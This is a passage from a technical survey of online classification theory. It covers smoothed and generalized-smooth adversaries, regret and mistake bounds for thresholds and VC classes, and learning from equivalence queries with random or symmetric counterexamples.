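For T = 1,000,000 and σ = 0.001, q is about 0.032 and N is about 31,600, so a new midpoint appears roughly once every 32 rounds. Blanchard's formula guarantees about 2,600 mistakes, about 85 times the bound of 31 for a known base measure. The constant 1/12 is convenient for the general proof but loose here, because the learner errs on about half of the midpoints and so makes about 15,800 mistakes against this adversary. Over a billion rounds, the formula gives about 83,000 mistakes, while the bound for a known base measure rises only to 41.

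These totals are compatible with an error rate that approaches zero. The guaranteed error rate falls from 0.26% over a million rounds to 0.008% over a billion. But in games shorter than about 4,000 rounds, the smaller term is T/24, so the adversary can force errors in at least 1/24 of the rounds no matter how the learner plays.

A learner that knew this base measure could use it to locate the target, because the midpoints close in on the target. The bound of 31 would also apply to that learner, since it holds for isolated points as well. In the earlier bound, a guess at the base measure that was wrong by a factor of C added only log₂ C mistakes. That bound does not cover a uniform guess here, because a uniform guess gives each midpoint probability zero, so no finite C exists.

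Even a weak adversary can exploit a learner that does not know the base measure. At σ = 0.5, the adversary can at most double the base probability of any set, yet the formula still guarantees 83 mistakes in a million rounds, compared with fewer than 22 when the learner knows the base measure.

Like the original bisection, the construction requires unlimited precision. To bisect 31,600 times, the adversary needs inputs with about that many binary digits. On ordinary 64-bit numbers, the halving algorithm makes at most 61 mistakes, whatever the base measure is. The lower bound also doesn't apply when the spread comes from uniform noise of a known width, because the learner then knows a suitable base measure. The bound matters more for classes too large for the halving algorithm and inputs whose distribution nobody can describe.

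### Fitting the past

Empirical risk minimization means picking the rule that best fits the data so far. On realizable data, this can be any rule that agrees with all the labels. The method does not use a base measure.

Block and colleagues analyse fitting the past on well-specified data, where labels may be noisy but their average at each input, given everything that has happened before, equals the value of one fixed rule in the class. For a class of VC dimension d, they prove that the total squared error over T rounds is at most of order √(dT)/σ, up to logarithmic factors. On realizable yes-or-no data, the total squared error equals the number of mistakes. In *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, Chen and Yu (2026) cite a sharper bound of order √(dT/σ), after correcting its dependence on the noise. This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so in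 the worst case no learner that lacks the base measure can do much better than fit the past.

The proof is difficult because the next input may come from a distribution unlike the earlier ones. Block and colleagues deal with this by counting surprises. In a sequence of T numbers between 0 and 1 that starts with a 1, a later round is a surprise if its number is at least K times the average of all the numbers before it. Whatever the rest of the sequence is, at most a fraction ε of the T rounds can be surprises, provided K is at least 2 ln(T)/ε. With a million rounds and ε = 1%, K is about 2,760.

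The proof applies this to the sequence of densities that the adversary's distributions have at a fixed point, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a 1 added at the start. Outside the surprising rounds, the current density is less than K times the average of the earlier numbers, so a rule that would do well on fresh inputs from the earlier distributions also has a limited chance of error now. A smaller ε means fewer surprising rounds but a larger K, and choosing ε to balance the two gives the √T.

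On independent data, a learner that fits the past makes a total number of errors that grows only with log T. Block and colleagues give an example showing that it can do much worse on smoothed data, even with a uniform base measure. The correct answer is always "no", and the learner predicts "yes" whenever that is consistent with past data. The adversary draws each input uniformly from a window of width σ, which starts at the left end of the line and moves a small step s to the right after every mistake. After each move, a part of the window at least s wide contains no earlier inputs, so the chance of a mistake is at least s/σ in each round until the window reaches the right end. Smaller steps allow more mistakes before then but make a mistake less likely in each round.

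With the adversary's best step size, the learner makes at least ½√(T(1 − σ)/σ) mistakes in expectation, which is again about 15,800 in the running example. The earlier adversary, which moved its window by a full width each time, forced only 1,000 mistakes.

Chen and Yu find that this method also requires the inputs to be smooth given everything that has happened, including the earlier labels. They construct a case in which the next input looks spread out given the earlier inputs alone, but noise in the earlier labels reveals where it will fall. The error of the best-fitting rule then grows in proportion to T, so even the vanishing error rate is lost.

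### Covers made from past inputs

When labels are arbitrary, a learner that predicts with the rule that best fits past labels can fail even with one possible input. If that input's labels alternate between yes and no, the learner can be wrong in every round, while "always yes" is wrong in half of them. Blanchard gave the first learner whose regret per round falls to zero for arbitrary labels and an unknown base measure, for every class with a finite VC dimension.

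The simpler of his two methods, Cover, uses past inputs in place of the base measure. It divides the game into K epochs of equal length. At the start of each epoch, it lists every way the class can label the inputs seen so far and keeps one rule for each labeling. For thresholds, n distinct past inputs give at most n + 1 rules. Cover then runs Hedge on the rules it kept until the epoch ends.

Increasing the number of epochs, K, raises one part of the regret and lowers another. Leaving out logarithms and taking d = 1, Hedge contributes about √(T/K) per epoch, or √(KT) in total. The other part arises because two rules that agree on all past inputs may disagree on new ones. If they disagree on a fraction q of the inputs in an epoch, this can add qT/K mistakes. But the smoothness condition allows only about 1/(qσ) such epochs, so the total is about T/(Kσ) for any q. In the running example, the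 two parts are equal at 10,000 epochs of 100 rounds, where each is about 100,000. In general, Cover's regret is of order (dT²/σ)^(1/3), again without logarithms.

R-Cover, short for recursive covering, improves this to order √(dT/σ) by using epochs of many lengths at once. Each run of the method covers a stretch of rounds and starts from an assumed labeling of the earlier inputs. It works as follows:

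1. It fixes one rule that agrees with the assumed labeling, as a fallback.
2. It splits its stretch into two halves.
3. In the first half, it uses a version of Hedge to choose between the fallback and a smaller run of R-Cover with the same assumed labeling.
4. Before the second half, it lists every way to label the first half's inputs that some rule in the class could produce together with the assumed labeling.
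5. In the second half, it chooses between the fallback and a separate smaller run for each of these labelings.

The smallest runs use only their fallback rule. The labelings are hypothetical because the observed labels may not fit any rule in the class. One labeling always agrees with the best rule, and Hedge has to find it. Blanchard's version of Hedge also adds fewer mistakes when its options seldom differ, so it adds few during a stretch in which the old rules still work.

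The method does not need to know the base measure or σ. In the running example, √(T/σ) is about 31,600, or 3.2% of the rounds, but Blanchard's bound multiplies this by (ln T)^(5/2), which is about 700, and by an unspecified constant. Even if that constant were 1, the bound would be below the trivial limit of T only for games longer than about six billion rounds. The bound therefore shows how fast the regret grows but is not useful for a game of a million rounds. R-Cover is also far too slow to run at that scale. With thresholds and half a million distinct inputs in the first half, the second half begins with 500,001 smaller runs, each of which branches again.

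### Efficient learners

In October 2026 Voitovych and colleagues found a fast method for the same problem. In each round, their learner adds a fresh standard normal random number to every past label (+1 or −1), finds the rule that agrees best with the altered labels, and predicts with it. The plain method fails on alternating labels because a single new label can predictably flip its choice of rule, and the noise prevents this. The learner needs only one optimization per round and does not need to know the base measure, σ or T.

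Its regret is of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors. This is √d times R-Cover's regret, so the two match for thresholds, where d = 1. Voitovych and colleagues had spent July and August on a weaker bound that grew as T^(3/4). They report that GPT 6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, proposed the switch to normal noise on September 6, and that they completed the proof in further exchanges with it.

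In *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, Buzaglo and Hazan (2026) independently analysed nearly the same method for σ = 1, where the inputs are independent draws from one unknown distribution and an adversary chooses each label after seeing the input. They prove regret of order √(dT), up to logarithms, without the extra √d. Alessandro Lazaric and Rémi Munos asked in 2012 whether a learner that relies on ordinary optimization can match the regret of one that keeps a weight for every rule, and this result settles the question.

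Their proof bounds the probability that the next input falls where the nearly best rules disagree. They rely on the inputs being independent, so that earlier inputs indicate how large that region is. Under general smoothing the inputs can depend on one another, so Voitovych and colleagues had to use a sharper version of the surprise argument instead.

### Numbers and probabilities

Chen and Yu extend the theory to rules that output a number between −1 and 1, with the squared difference from the true value as the loss. In this setting, Blanchard had compared the learner only with a rule fixed before the inputs are drawn, and had left open whether a learner could compete with the best rule in hindsight. A learner using Chen and Yu's method, Hedge-Cover, can do so with regret of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithms, where d is now the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for numerical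 rules.

Hedge-Cover runs Hedge on a collection of forecasters. Each forecaster has a preset list of rounds in which it predicts preset values. In every other round, it predicts with a rule that agrees with all its own past predictions. For any rule in the class, one of these forecasters matches the rule's predictions almost exactly, using preset values only in the rounds where the forecaster would otherwise disagree with the rule. The smoothness condition limits the number of those rounds to about √(dT/σ), and Hedge starts with more weight on forecasters with short lists. The method is purely theoretical, because for a million rounds the number of forecasters has about 6.3 million digits.

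Chen and Yu also prove a matching lower bound for linear predictors, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. With two or more features and any σ below 1, an adversary can force regret of order √(dT(1 − σ)/σ). Not knowing the base measure therefore also increases regret for one of the most common families of rules in statistics. With a single feature, regret grows only logarithmically, so thresholds are harder to learn than one-feature linear predictors even though both classes have dimension 1.

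The gap is especially wide for probability forecasts. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) studies learners that assign a probability to each possible label. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave the true label, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 90%, 4.6 for 1%, and infinite for zero. The learners therefore mix every forecast with a small share of the uniform distribution, which limits the loss from any single error.

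If some rule in the class gives the true probabilities, Liu and Roy obtain regret of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors, for classes whose complexity is comparable to a VC dimension of d. They also show that an adversary can force about this much regret even if it ignores the learner's forecasts. When the learner knows the base measure, Alankrita Bhatt, Nika Haghtalab and Abhishek Shetty had earlier obtained regret of order d, up to logarithmic factors, even for arbitrary labels.

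## How free an adversary can be before thresholds become unlearnable

A σ-smooth adversary can raise the probability of any set of inputs by a factor of at most 1/σ. Thresholds remain learnable under much looser limits. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026) determines how loose the limits can be. In its setting, the adversary chooses a distribution from a fixed family in each round, and the learner sees an input drawn from that distribution but not the distribution itself. The inputs are independent draws if the family contains a single distribution, and the adversary is unrestricted if the family contains every distribution.

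The result is about the weakest guarantee, that the error rate falls to zero. Thresholds on [0,1] have no mistake bound even when the family contains only the uniform distribution.

### Generalized smoothness

A family is generalized smooth if some base measure μ₀ and some non-decreasing function ρ satisfy

μ(A) ≤ ρ(μ₀(A)) for every distribution μ in the family and every set A,

where ρ(x) approaches zero as x does. The σ-smooth case is ρ(x) = x/σ. In general, a set with very little base probability still receives little probability from the adversary, but the ratio between the two can be arbitrarily large.

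For example, suppose the adversary picks any point c between 0 and 1. Nature draws a number u uniformly from [0,1] and places the input at distance u²/2 from c, to the left or right with equal probability. An input that would fall outside [0,1] wraps around to the other end. An interval of length x centered on c then has probability √x, and no set of the same total length has a higher probability, so ρ(x) = √x works with a uniform base measure.

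This family is not σ-smooth for any σ, whatever the base measure. The line holds about 1/x disjoint intervals of length x, and each would need a base probability of at least σ√x. Their total probability would then be at least about σ/√x, which exceeds 1 when x is small enough.

The median rule still works here. With ρ in place of division by σ, its earlier bound becomes, for any whole number K,

expected mistakes ≤ K + T · ρ(2^−(K+1)).

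With ρ(x) = √x, a million rounds and K = 39, this formula gives fewer than 40 mistakes. If ρ falls very slowly, for instance as 1/log₂(2/x), the best choice of K gives just under 2,000. Because ρ approaches zero, a large enough K makes the second term as small a fraction of T as we like. The error rate therefore always goes to zero as T grows, but the number of mistakes need not be logarithmic.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the following statements about a family are equivalent:

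- The family is generalized smooth.
- For every class of finite VC dimension and every ε > 0, some learner keeps its regret below εT in all sufficiently long games, whatever the labels.
- For every way of ordering the inputs, some learner's error rate on thresholds under that ordering falls to zero when the data are realizable.

A mail filter could order messages by suspicion score, by length or by the age of the sender's account, and each ordering has its own class of thresholds. If a family of adversaries satisfies the third statement, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against that family, with an error rate that holds against all its adversaries. The third statement therefore implies the second, although it covers only thresholds and allows the error rate to fall more slowly against some adversaries than against others.

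Testing the limits of an adversary's freedom requires classes with uncountably many thresholds. If the thresholds can be listed, they are learnable even against an unrestricted adversary, provided the target is fixed in advance.

The theorem covers limits that apply to each round separately. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) instead constrains the whole input process by assuming that an approximate simulator of it exists. Inputs can then depend strongly on one another, but the paper's guarantees generally do not cover adversarial labels.

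### Bisection over regions

The proof depends on a family's fragmentation number N(ε), the largest number of disjoint regions that can each receive probability at least ε from some distribution in the family. For the family of all σ-smooth distributions with a uniform base measure, N(ε) is 1/(σε), rounded down, which is 100,000 for σ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01. For the family with ρ(x) = √x, it is 1/ε², or 10,000 for the same ε. For an unrestricted adversary, it is infinite because any point can receive probability 1.

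In a generalized smooth family, N(ε) is finite for every ε, because a region that can receive probability ε must have at least a certain positive base probability, and only finitely many disjoint regions can have that much.

Suppose instead that infinitely many disjoint regions can each receive probability ε. Assign the regions to the fractions between 0 and 1, so that each fraction is the position of exactly one region. For each cut-off r, let a rule say yes on all regions with positions up to r and no everywhere else. These rules are thresholds under an unusual ordering, and the adversary can bisect the positions:

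1. It finds the region at the midpoint of the current interval of positions and chooses a distribution that gives this region probability at least ε/2.
2. It works out which answer the learner is less likely to give there and makes that answer correct.
3. It keeps the half of the interval that agrees with this answer, then trims it to a narrow stretch next to the midpoint.

The adversary has to trim because most inputs may miss the chosen region and land in others, where the learner could infer the target from their labels. It trims until the chance that any input so far has landed inside the new interval is at most ε/8. The learner then errs with probability at least ε/8 in each round, so it makes at least εT/8 mistakes in expectation. Even an oblivious adversary can do this by calculating its distributions and the final cut-off before play.

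### A base measure built from the adversary's own options

If N(ε) is finite for every ε, Blanchard and colleagues construct a base measure from the family. For a given ε, they collect distributions one at a time. At each step they look for a region that receives total probability at most ε/N(ε) from the distributions collected so far, but at least 2ε from some other distribution in the family. If they find such a region, they add that other distribution to the collection.

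The search must end within N(ε) steps. Removing from each region its overlap with later regions reduces its mass by at most ε, so the remaining pieces are disjoint and each still receives mass at least ε. By definition, there can be at most N(ε) such pieces.

The average of the collected distributions serves as a base measure at the scale ε. If a region has probability at most ε/N(ε)² under this average, every distribution in the family gives it probability less than 2ε, since otherwise the search would have continued. Mixing the averages for smaller and smaller values of ε, with decreasing weights, produces one base measure that works at every scale.

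A base measure also gives the finite sets of stand-ins on which Hedge can run. Blanchard and colleagues show that such sets exist for every class of finite VC dimension if and only if the family is generalized smooth. They prove a parallel result for differential privacy, which requires that changing one training example barely affects the distribution of the learner's output.

### Regret and the fragmentation number

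When the learner knows the family, its regret for a class of VC dimension d is at most of order

√(dT ln(T·N(ε))) + εT

for whichever ε makes this smallest. The second term covers the occasional inputs that land where the adversary's distribution is too concentrated. The rest behave like inputs from a σ-smooth adversary.

In the other direction, whenever N(ε) is at least 3d, there is a class of VC dimension at most d on which every learner has regret of at least order

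min( √(εdT ln(N(ε)/d)), εT ).

Here the adversary chooses the region in about a fraction ε of the rounds and plays the unrestricted game on those rounds. Both bounds contain N(ε) only inside a logarithm, so a family with a million reachable regions is not much harder for the learner than one with a thousand.

Mistake bounds are weaker when the learner doesn't know the family. On realizable data, fitting the past still achieves a vanishing error rate for every generalized smooth family, and R-Cover does so for arbitrary labels. But the bound for fitting the past is of order √(dT·ρ(x)/x) + ρ(x)T for the best choice of x, up to logarithmic factors. With ρ(x) = √x, d = 1 and a million rounds, the best x is about 0.0001 and each term is about 10,000. The median rule, which knows the base measure, makes fewer than 40 mistakes against the same family.

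### A few aimed inputs among many random ones

Suppose the adversary chooses each input with probability ε, and otherwise the input is drawn uniformly from [0,1]. This could happen when a few attackers share a service with many ordinary users. However small ε is, the adversary can give any point probability ε, so N(ε) is infinite and the family is not generalized smooth.

To see what this costs, draw the target cut-off uniformly from [0,1]. The adversary aims each of its inputs at the midpoint of the interval of cut-offs that fit all the labels so far. Given those labels, the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval. The correct answer at the midpoint is therefore a fair coin toss, and any learner errs there with probability one half. Over T rounds, every learner expects at least

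εT/2 mistakes.

For ε = 0.001, at least one fixed cut-off causes at least 500 mistakes over a million rounds, and for a billion rounds the figure is 500,000. This holds even if the learner knows ε, the adversary's strategy and which inputs are aimed. The uniform inputs shrink the interval of possible cut-offs but do not help with the aimed ones, because the adversary bisects whatever interval is left.

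The median rule comes within about a factor of two of this limit. It may err on all of the roughly 1,000 aimed inputs among the million. On the uniform inputs it makes fewer than 21 mistakes in expectation, because the aimed inputs can only shrink the open interval. The best achievable long-run error rate therefore lies between ε/2 and ε, which is 0.05% to 0.1% here.

The fragmentation number shows a similar floor for arbitrary labels. It is infinite at 0.001 but only 999 at 0.002, because a region must be at least about 0.001 long to receive probability 0.002. With constants set to one, the upper bound on regret is then about 6,550 over a million rounds, or 0.66%. As a share of rounds, the bound falls to about 0.22% over a billion rounds, nearly all of it from the term εT, which grows in proportion to T.

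Like earlier bisections, this one needs very precise inputs, here with about 1,000 binary digits.

### Weaker conditions for particular classes

A family of distributions can fail the general test and still allow a particular class to be learned. Blanchard and Kpotufe worked out the conditions for individual classes. For ordinary thresholds on [0,1], the inequality μ(A) ≤ ρ(μ₀(A)) only has to hold when A is an interval. Equivalently, for every ε, finitely many cuts must divide [0,1] into pieces whose interiors each have probability at most ε under every distribution in the family.

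Ordinary thresholds are learnable, for example, when the adversary picks any prime p and the input is drawn uniformly from the fractions 1/p, 2/p, …, (p − 1)/p. For large p, these fractions are evenly spread, so short intervals receive little probability. The small primes contribute only finitely many points, and we can cut the line at each of them.

However, the family is not generalized smooth, because each of infinitely many disjoint regions can receive probability 1: the fractions with denominator 2, those with denominator 3, those with denominator 5, and so on. If the rules order inputs by denominator, in a sequence suited to bisection, the adversary can make even a randomized learner wrong half the time.

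For linear classifiers, the inequality only has to hold for strips between two parallel boundaries. The result also covers polynomial classifiers and the final layer of a neural network whose other layers stay fixed.

For both thresholds and linear classifiers, Blanchard and Kpotufe give a learner that needs no knowledge of the family and achieves a vanishing error rate whenever any learner can. On realizable threshold data, it is the cautious learner, which predicts yes only when an earlier label implies it. This learner can be much slower than the median rule. For linear classifiers, the learner finds the region where all remaining rules predict yes and the region where they all predict no, then predicts the label of the nearer region.

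### When reacting to earlier draws helps the adversary

For thresholds and linear classifiers, a family that is learnable against oblivious adversaries is also learnable against adaptive ones. This can fail for other classes, as the following construction shows.

Let each input be a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each rule is defined by one list, and its positive inputs are that list and its prefixes. For example, the positive inputs of the rule for (0.3, 0.8, 0.1) are (0.3), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.8, 0.1). This class has VC dimension 1. In each round the adversary chooses a list, possibly empty, and a number drawn uniformly from [0,1] is appended to it.

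Against an oblivious adversary, "always no" does as well as any rule fixed in advance, because such a rule labels only finitely many lists yes and the random extension hits one of them with probability zero. An adaptive adversary can toss a coin for each label. After a yes, it continues from the new list, and after a no, it goes back to the previous one. Because the labels are random, any learner is wrong half the time, even though the rule defined by the longest list labeled yes fits every label.

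Blanchard and Kpotufe describe the adaptive case recursively. An adversary can prolong the game by k rounds if it can give probability at least ε to inputs where, after either answer, it can still prolong the game by k − 1 rounds. A class is learnable against a family exactly when, for every ε, there is a largest such k, called k(ε). The learner predicts the answer that leaves the adversary the longer game, much as Littlestone's learner picks the answer whose group of rules has the larger dimension. On realizable data, its expected number of mistakes is at most of order k(ε) + εT.

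For σ-smooth adversaries and a class of VC dimension d, this gives a bound of order d log(T/σ). So on realizable data, the bound grows logarithmically in T for every class of finite VC dimension, as it does for thresholds and linear classifiers, if the learner knows the base measure and has unlimited computation.

Adaptivity matters only for particular combinations of class and family. If every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against oblivious adversaries from a family, then the family is generalized smooth, and every such class is also learnable against adaptive adversaries.

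### Classes that smoothing does not rescue

These positive results assume two possible labels, and most also assume a finite VC dimension. *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2024) shows how learning can fail without those assumptions, even when σ = 1 and the inputs are independent and uniform.

The main example has infinitely many labels. Each rule has a finite list of inputs and an equally long string of bits. It labels the nth input on the list with the whole list and the first n bits, and it labels any input not on the list with the list and a star. This class is easy to learn from independent examples of a fixed target, because the label with the most bits determines all the others in the sample, and a fresh example seldom lies further along the list than every earlier one.

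In the online game, nature draws all T inputs, and the adversary uses them as the list and tosses T coins for the bits. The first label reveals the whole list to the learner, but each new label contains a bit the learner has not seen. Every learner therefore makes at least T/2 mistakes in expectation, although one rule fits all the data.

The adversary must see all T inputs before it chooses the first label, since that label contains them. Raman and colleagues leave open whether a similar example exists when each label may depend only on the inputs so far. They also prove that the problem disappears with finitely many labels. With K labels, the regret is at most

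12√(T·G·ln(41TK/σ²)),

where G is the graph dimension, a version of the VC dimension for more than two labels. Because K appears inside a logarithm, this type of example can force errors at a constant rate only if the number of labels is enormous. For a million rounds, their construction needs a number of labels that is itself millions of digits long.

Another of their examples has only two labels but an infinite VC dimension. The class contains every rule that labels finitely many points in [0,1] "yes" and the rest "no". The inputs are drawn uniformly and labeled by fair coin tosses. With probability 1 the inputs are all different, so some rule in the class matches every label, yet every learner again makes at least T/2 mistakes in expectation. A single stand-in, "always no", agrees with each rule except on a set that has probability zero under the base distribution. A finite set of stand-ins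 is therefore not enough when the VC dimension is infinite.

If the finite sets may contain only rational numbers, the VC dimension is still infinite, but a uniform draw is rational with probability zero. All the rules then agree on every input that occurs, so the class is trivial to learn. For classes of infinite VC dimension, learnability can therefore depend on how the rules relate to the base measure.

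In *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, Hanneke and Wang (2026) study unlimited label sets when the learner knows the sequence of inputs in advance. They characterize the learnable classes and find that, on realizable data, the optimal number of mistakes either stays bounded or grows logarithmically.

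## Counterexamples found at random or returned by a symmetric rule

In the games so far, the learner labeled one input at a time and then received the correct label, whether or not it had erred. A developer who releases an AI system commits to an answer for every input at once, and hears mainly about failures. Learning theory models this with a separate game, in which the learner publishes a whole rule and receives a counterexample. For finite classes, mild limits on the choice of counterexample keep the expected number of rounds small. For thresholds on [0,1], the number of failures is still unbounded, but if testers search at random, each new failure tends to take more effort to find than the last.

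### Equivalence queries

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defined the game as follows:

1. The learner publishes a rule from the hypothesis class.
2. If the rule is the target, the game ends.
3. Otherwise the learner receives a counterexample with its correct label and publishes another rule.

Each published rule is an equivalence query, a question of whether the rule is equivalent to the target. Angluin placed no limit on which counterexample could be returned, so a learner's guarantee has to hold for the least helpful one.

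Even a very simple class can take a long time to learn when a hostile adversary chooses the counterexamples. In the class of singletons on n points, each rule labels exactly one point "yes". Suppose the learner proposes the rule for point 17 and is wrong. The only counterexamples are point 17 and the point the target labels "yes". The adversary returns point 17, which eliminates only that rule. It can do this n − 1 times, or 999 times for 1,000 points. Angluin showed that the learner does no better if it can also ask for the correct label of any point.

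The online learner that predicts "no" until its first correction makes only one mistake on this class, but here it can't publish "always no" because that rule is not a singleton. If the learner could publish any rule, the two games would be nearly the same, and halving would need only about log₂ n queries. Chase and Freitag (2019), in *Bounds in Query Learning*, derive from Littlestone's theorems that a learner allowed to publish any rule needs exactly d + 1 queries in the worst case, where d is the Littlestone dimension.

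*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to keep the learner within its class. Developers usually update the parameters of a fixed architecture, and a majority vote over many rules can take a lot of computation to run. The vote can also be incoherent. Suppose the rules are rankings of three items, and the rankings that fit all reports so far are ABC, BCA and CAB. A majority puts A above B, B above C and C above A, which is not a ranking.

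### Random counterexamples

Braverman and colleagues are motivated by the cycle in which developers deploy a model, collect complaints and update it, as when users flag a language model's responses. These users have no reason to pick the least informative complaint, so it may be more realistic to assume that they run into failures at random.

In *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, Angluin and Dohrn (2017) analyzed a learner that knows a probability distribution over the inputs. Each counterexample is drawn at random from that distribution, restricted to the inputs on which the published rule and the target disagree.

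For singletons under the uniform distribution, each counterexample is equally likely to be the learner's point or the target's point, so it reveals the target with probability one half. The expected number of counterexamples is therefore at most two, regardless of the number of points. This limit applies only to the average, so it is not a mistake bound. With 1,000 points, an unlucky learner could still receive its own point 999 times, although the chance of needing more than 20 counterexamples is below one in a million.

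Angluin and Dohrn proved that for any class of n rules, a learner can find the target with at most log₂ n queries on average, about 10 for 1,000 rules. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2018) gives a simpler method, in which the learner proposes the remaining rule that agrees most often with the majority vote. Each counterexample eliminates at least a quarter of the remaining rules on average, so the learner needs at most log_4/3 n counterexamples on average, about 24 for 1,000 rules.

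These bounds grow with the size n of the class, although the number of queries needed for singletons does not. The VC dimension cannot replace the size, because Angluin and Dohrn showed that the expected number of queries is at least the VC dimension but can be far larger. Chase, Freitag and Reyzin (2023), in *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression*, proved that a class of Littlestone dimension d needs at most 2d queries on average. Singletons on a million points have d = 1, so this bound is 2, while log₂ n is about 20.

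In their proof, Chase and colleagues draw an arrow from every rule to every other. The weight of the arrow from A to B is the average drop in Littlestone dimension when the learner publishes A and the target is B. The weights in the two directions add up to at least 1. Chase and colleagues show that arrows with weights below one half cannot form a closed loop. If every rule had such an arrow leading away from it, following these arrows through a finite class would eventually produce a loop. So at least one rule has none, and publishing it lowers the dimension by at least one half on average, whatever the target is. The total drop cannot exceed d, so the expected number of counterexamples is at most 2d.

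Braverman and colleagues found a shorter proof that also gives an explicit method for choosing a rule. The learner scores each remaining rule by the chance that a random input, labeled by that rule, leaves the Littlestone dimension unchanged, and publishes the rule with the highest score. Inputs on which the published rule and the target agree contribute equally to both scores, so the published rule must score at least as high as the target on the inputs where they disagree. On any such input, at most one of the two labels can leave the dimension unchanged. The target's label therefore does so at most half the time, and each counterexample lowers the dimension with probability at least one half.

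For singletons, a learner following the recipe publishes the least likely remaining point. The counterexample is then at least as likely to be the target's point as the learner's own, even when some points are far more common than others.

### Symmetric generators

Real complaints are seldom random draws from a known distribution. Users may work through a checklist and report the first failure, or look for the simplest example they can find. Braverman and colleagues cover these cases with a single condition on the counterexample generator, the possibly random procedure that picks the counterexample. Write CE(h, c | history) for the distribution of the counterexample when the learner publishes h, the target is c, and the history consists of the rules published earlier. The generator is symmetric if

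CE(h, c | history) = CE(c, h | history)

for every pair of different rules and every history. In other words, the choice may depend on which two rules disagree, but not on which of them is the learner's.

Returning the first failure on a fixed list is symmetric, because swapping the learner's hypothesis and the target doesn't change where they first disagree. Random counterexamples are a special case in which the list is a sequence of independent random inputs. The hostile adversary for singletons isn't symmetric, because it returns the point in the learner's hypothesis. If it had to return the smaller of the two points, the learner could guess the largest remaining point and learn the target from the first counterexample.

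Braverman and colleagues prove that for every finite class of Littlestone dimension d and every symmetric generator, some learner needs at most 2d + 1 rounds on average, including the round in which it publishes the target. The learner must know the generator. The bound holds even if the adversary changes the target during the game, provided that the new target fits all the counterexamples so far.

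### The proof as a game between two players

Let V be the current version space, with Littlestone dimension k ≥ 1. The learner picks a rule h from V to publish, and an opponent picks a target rule c from V, without either seeing the other's choice. If h and c are the same, the learner wins. Otherwise, the generator produces a counterexample, and the learner loses if the rules in V that agree with its label still have Littlestone dimension k.

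Let L(h, c) be the probability that the learner loses. Suppose h and c are different, and consider any counterexample x. As in Littlestone's proof, the rules in V that label x as h does and the rules that label it as c does cannot both have dimension k. If c is the target, the learner keeps the group that agrees with c. With the roles exchanged, it would keep the group that agrees with h. By symmetry, x has the same distribution either way, so

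L(h, c) + L(c, h) ≤ 1.

If the learner knew the probabilities with which the opponent picks its rule, it could pick its own rule with the same probabilities. Every pair (h, c) would then be as likely as (c, h), so the learner would lose at most half the time.

The learner doesn't know these probabilities. But by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player who must choose probabilities first in a finite game of this kind can guarantee as much as one who knows the opponent's probabilities. So the learner can use a single probability distribution over the rules in V and lose with probability at most one half against every possible target.

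Let E(k) be the largest expected number of remaining rounds when the version space has dimension k. In the worst case, the dimension stays the same half the time and falls by one the other half, which gives

E(k) ≤ 1 + ½E(k) + ½E(k − 1), and hence E(k) ≤ E(k − 1) + 2.

A version space of dimension 0 contains a single rule, so E(0) = 1 and E(d) ≤ 2d + 1. For singletons, where d = 1, the bound is three rounds.

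The dependence on d is unavoidable. Suppose the rules correspond to paths in a tree of depth d, like the one in the bisection argument, and the generator returns the input at the fork where the paths of the target and the learner's rule separate. This generator is symmetric. If coin tosses determine the target's path, the learner's rule follows it past each further fork with probability at most one half. Each counterexample therefore determines at most two levels of the path on average, so the learner needs at least d/2 rounds.

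Thresholds on [0,1] have trees of every depth, so symmetry alone does not give them a finite mistake bound. Symmetry removes only the extra mistakes caused by requiring the learner to publish rules from the class. With finitely many cut-offs, this requirement causes no extra mistakes, because the majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold.

### Infinite classes

The proof needs a finite class, and Braverman and colleagues show that the bound can fail without one. One example is the class of singletons on the positive integers, which still has Littlestone dimension 1, with random counterexamples drawn from the distribution that gives n probability 2^−n. If the learner publishes {1} and the target is {21}, the counterexample is 21 with probability about one in a million. Otherwise it is 1, and the learner finds out only that {1} is wrong. Whatever hypotheses the learner plans to publish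 in its first k rounds, some target is so unlikely that these rounds almost certainly show only that those hypotheses are wrong.

The method for finite classes fails because no whole number is the least likely. The minimax theorem also fails. If the generator returns the smaller of the two points, each player wants to name the larger number. A learner that knew the opponent's probabilities could match them, but for any fixed way of picking a number, there is some target for which the number picked is almost always too small.

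A learner that works through the list of rules in order still fails only finitely often for each target, as in the online game, but no single limit holds for all targets. Chase and colleagues restore a common bound by also drawing the target at random, from a distribution over a class whose rules can be listed. The expected number of queries, averaged over targets, is then of order d up to logarithmic factors.

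### Incomplete and one-sided reports

Users often flag an answer as wrong without giving the right one. With two labels this makes no difference, but with k labels each report rules out only one. Braverman and colleagues prove that, with this feedback, learning a finite class of dimension d against a symmetric generator takes at most order d·k·log k rounds on average, and that some classes require that many. For 100 labels, k ln k is about 460.

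One-sided reporting causes a different problem because it is never symmetric. Suppose a rule labels a request "yes" if the system should answer it, and users report harmful answers but never needless refusals. Every report then concerns a request that the published rule labels "yes" and the target labels "no". If the two rules traded places, every report would concern a request that the original published rule labels "no" and the original target labels "yes". No request belongs to both groups, so the swap changes which requests can be reported.

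The bound of 2d + 1 can then fail. With singletons, the learner's only harmful answer is at the point it guessed, so users can report nothing else. The learner may have to try up to 999 of 1,000 points, even if users choose at random among the harmful answers they find. Angluin had already analysed this kind of feedback as the subset query, which returns only inputs the learner wrongly includes. She also found that the opposite query, which returns only inputs the learner wrongly leaves out, reveals a singleton at once. Reports of needless refusals would do the same here.

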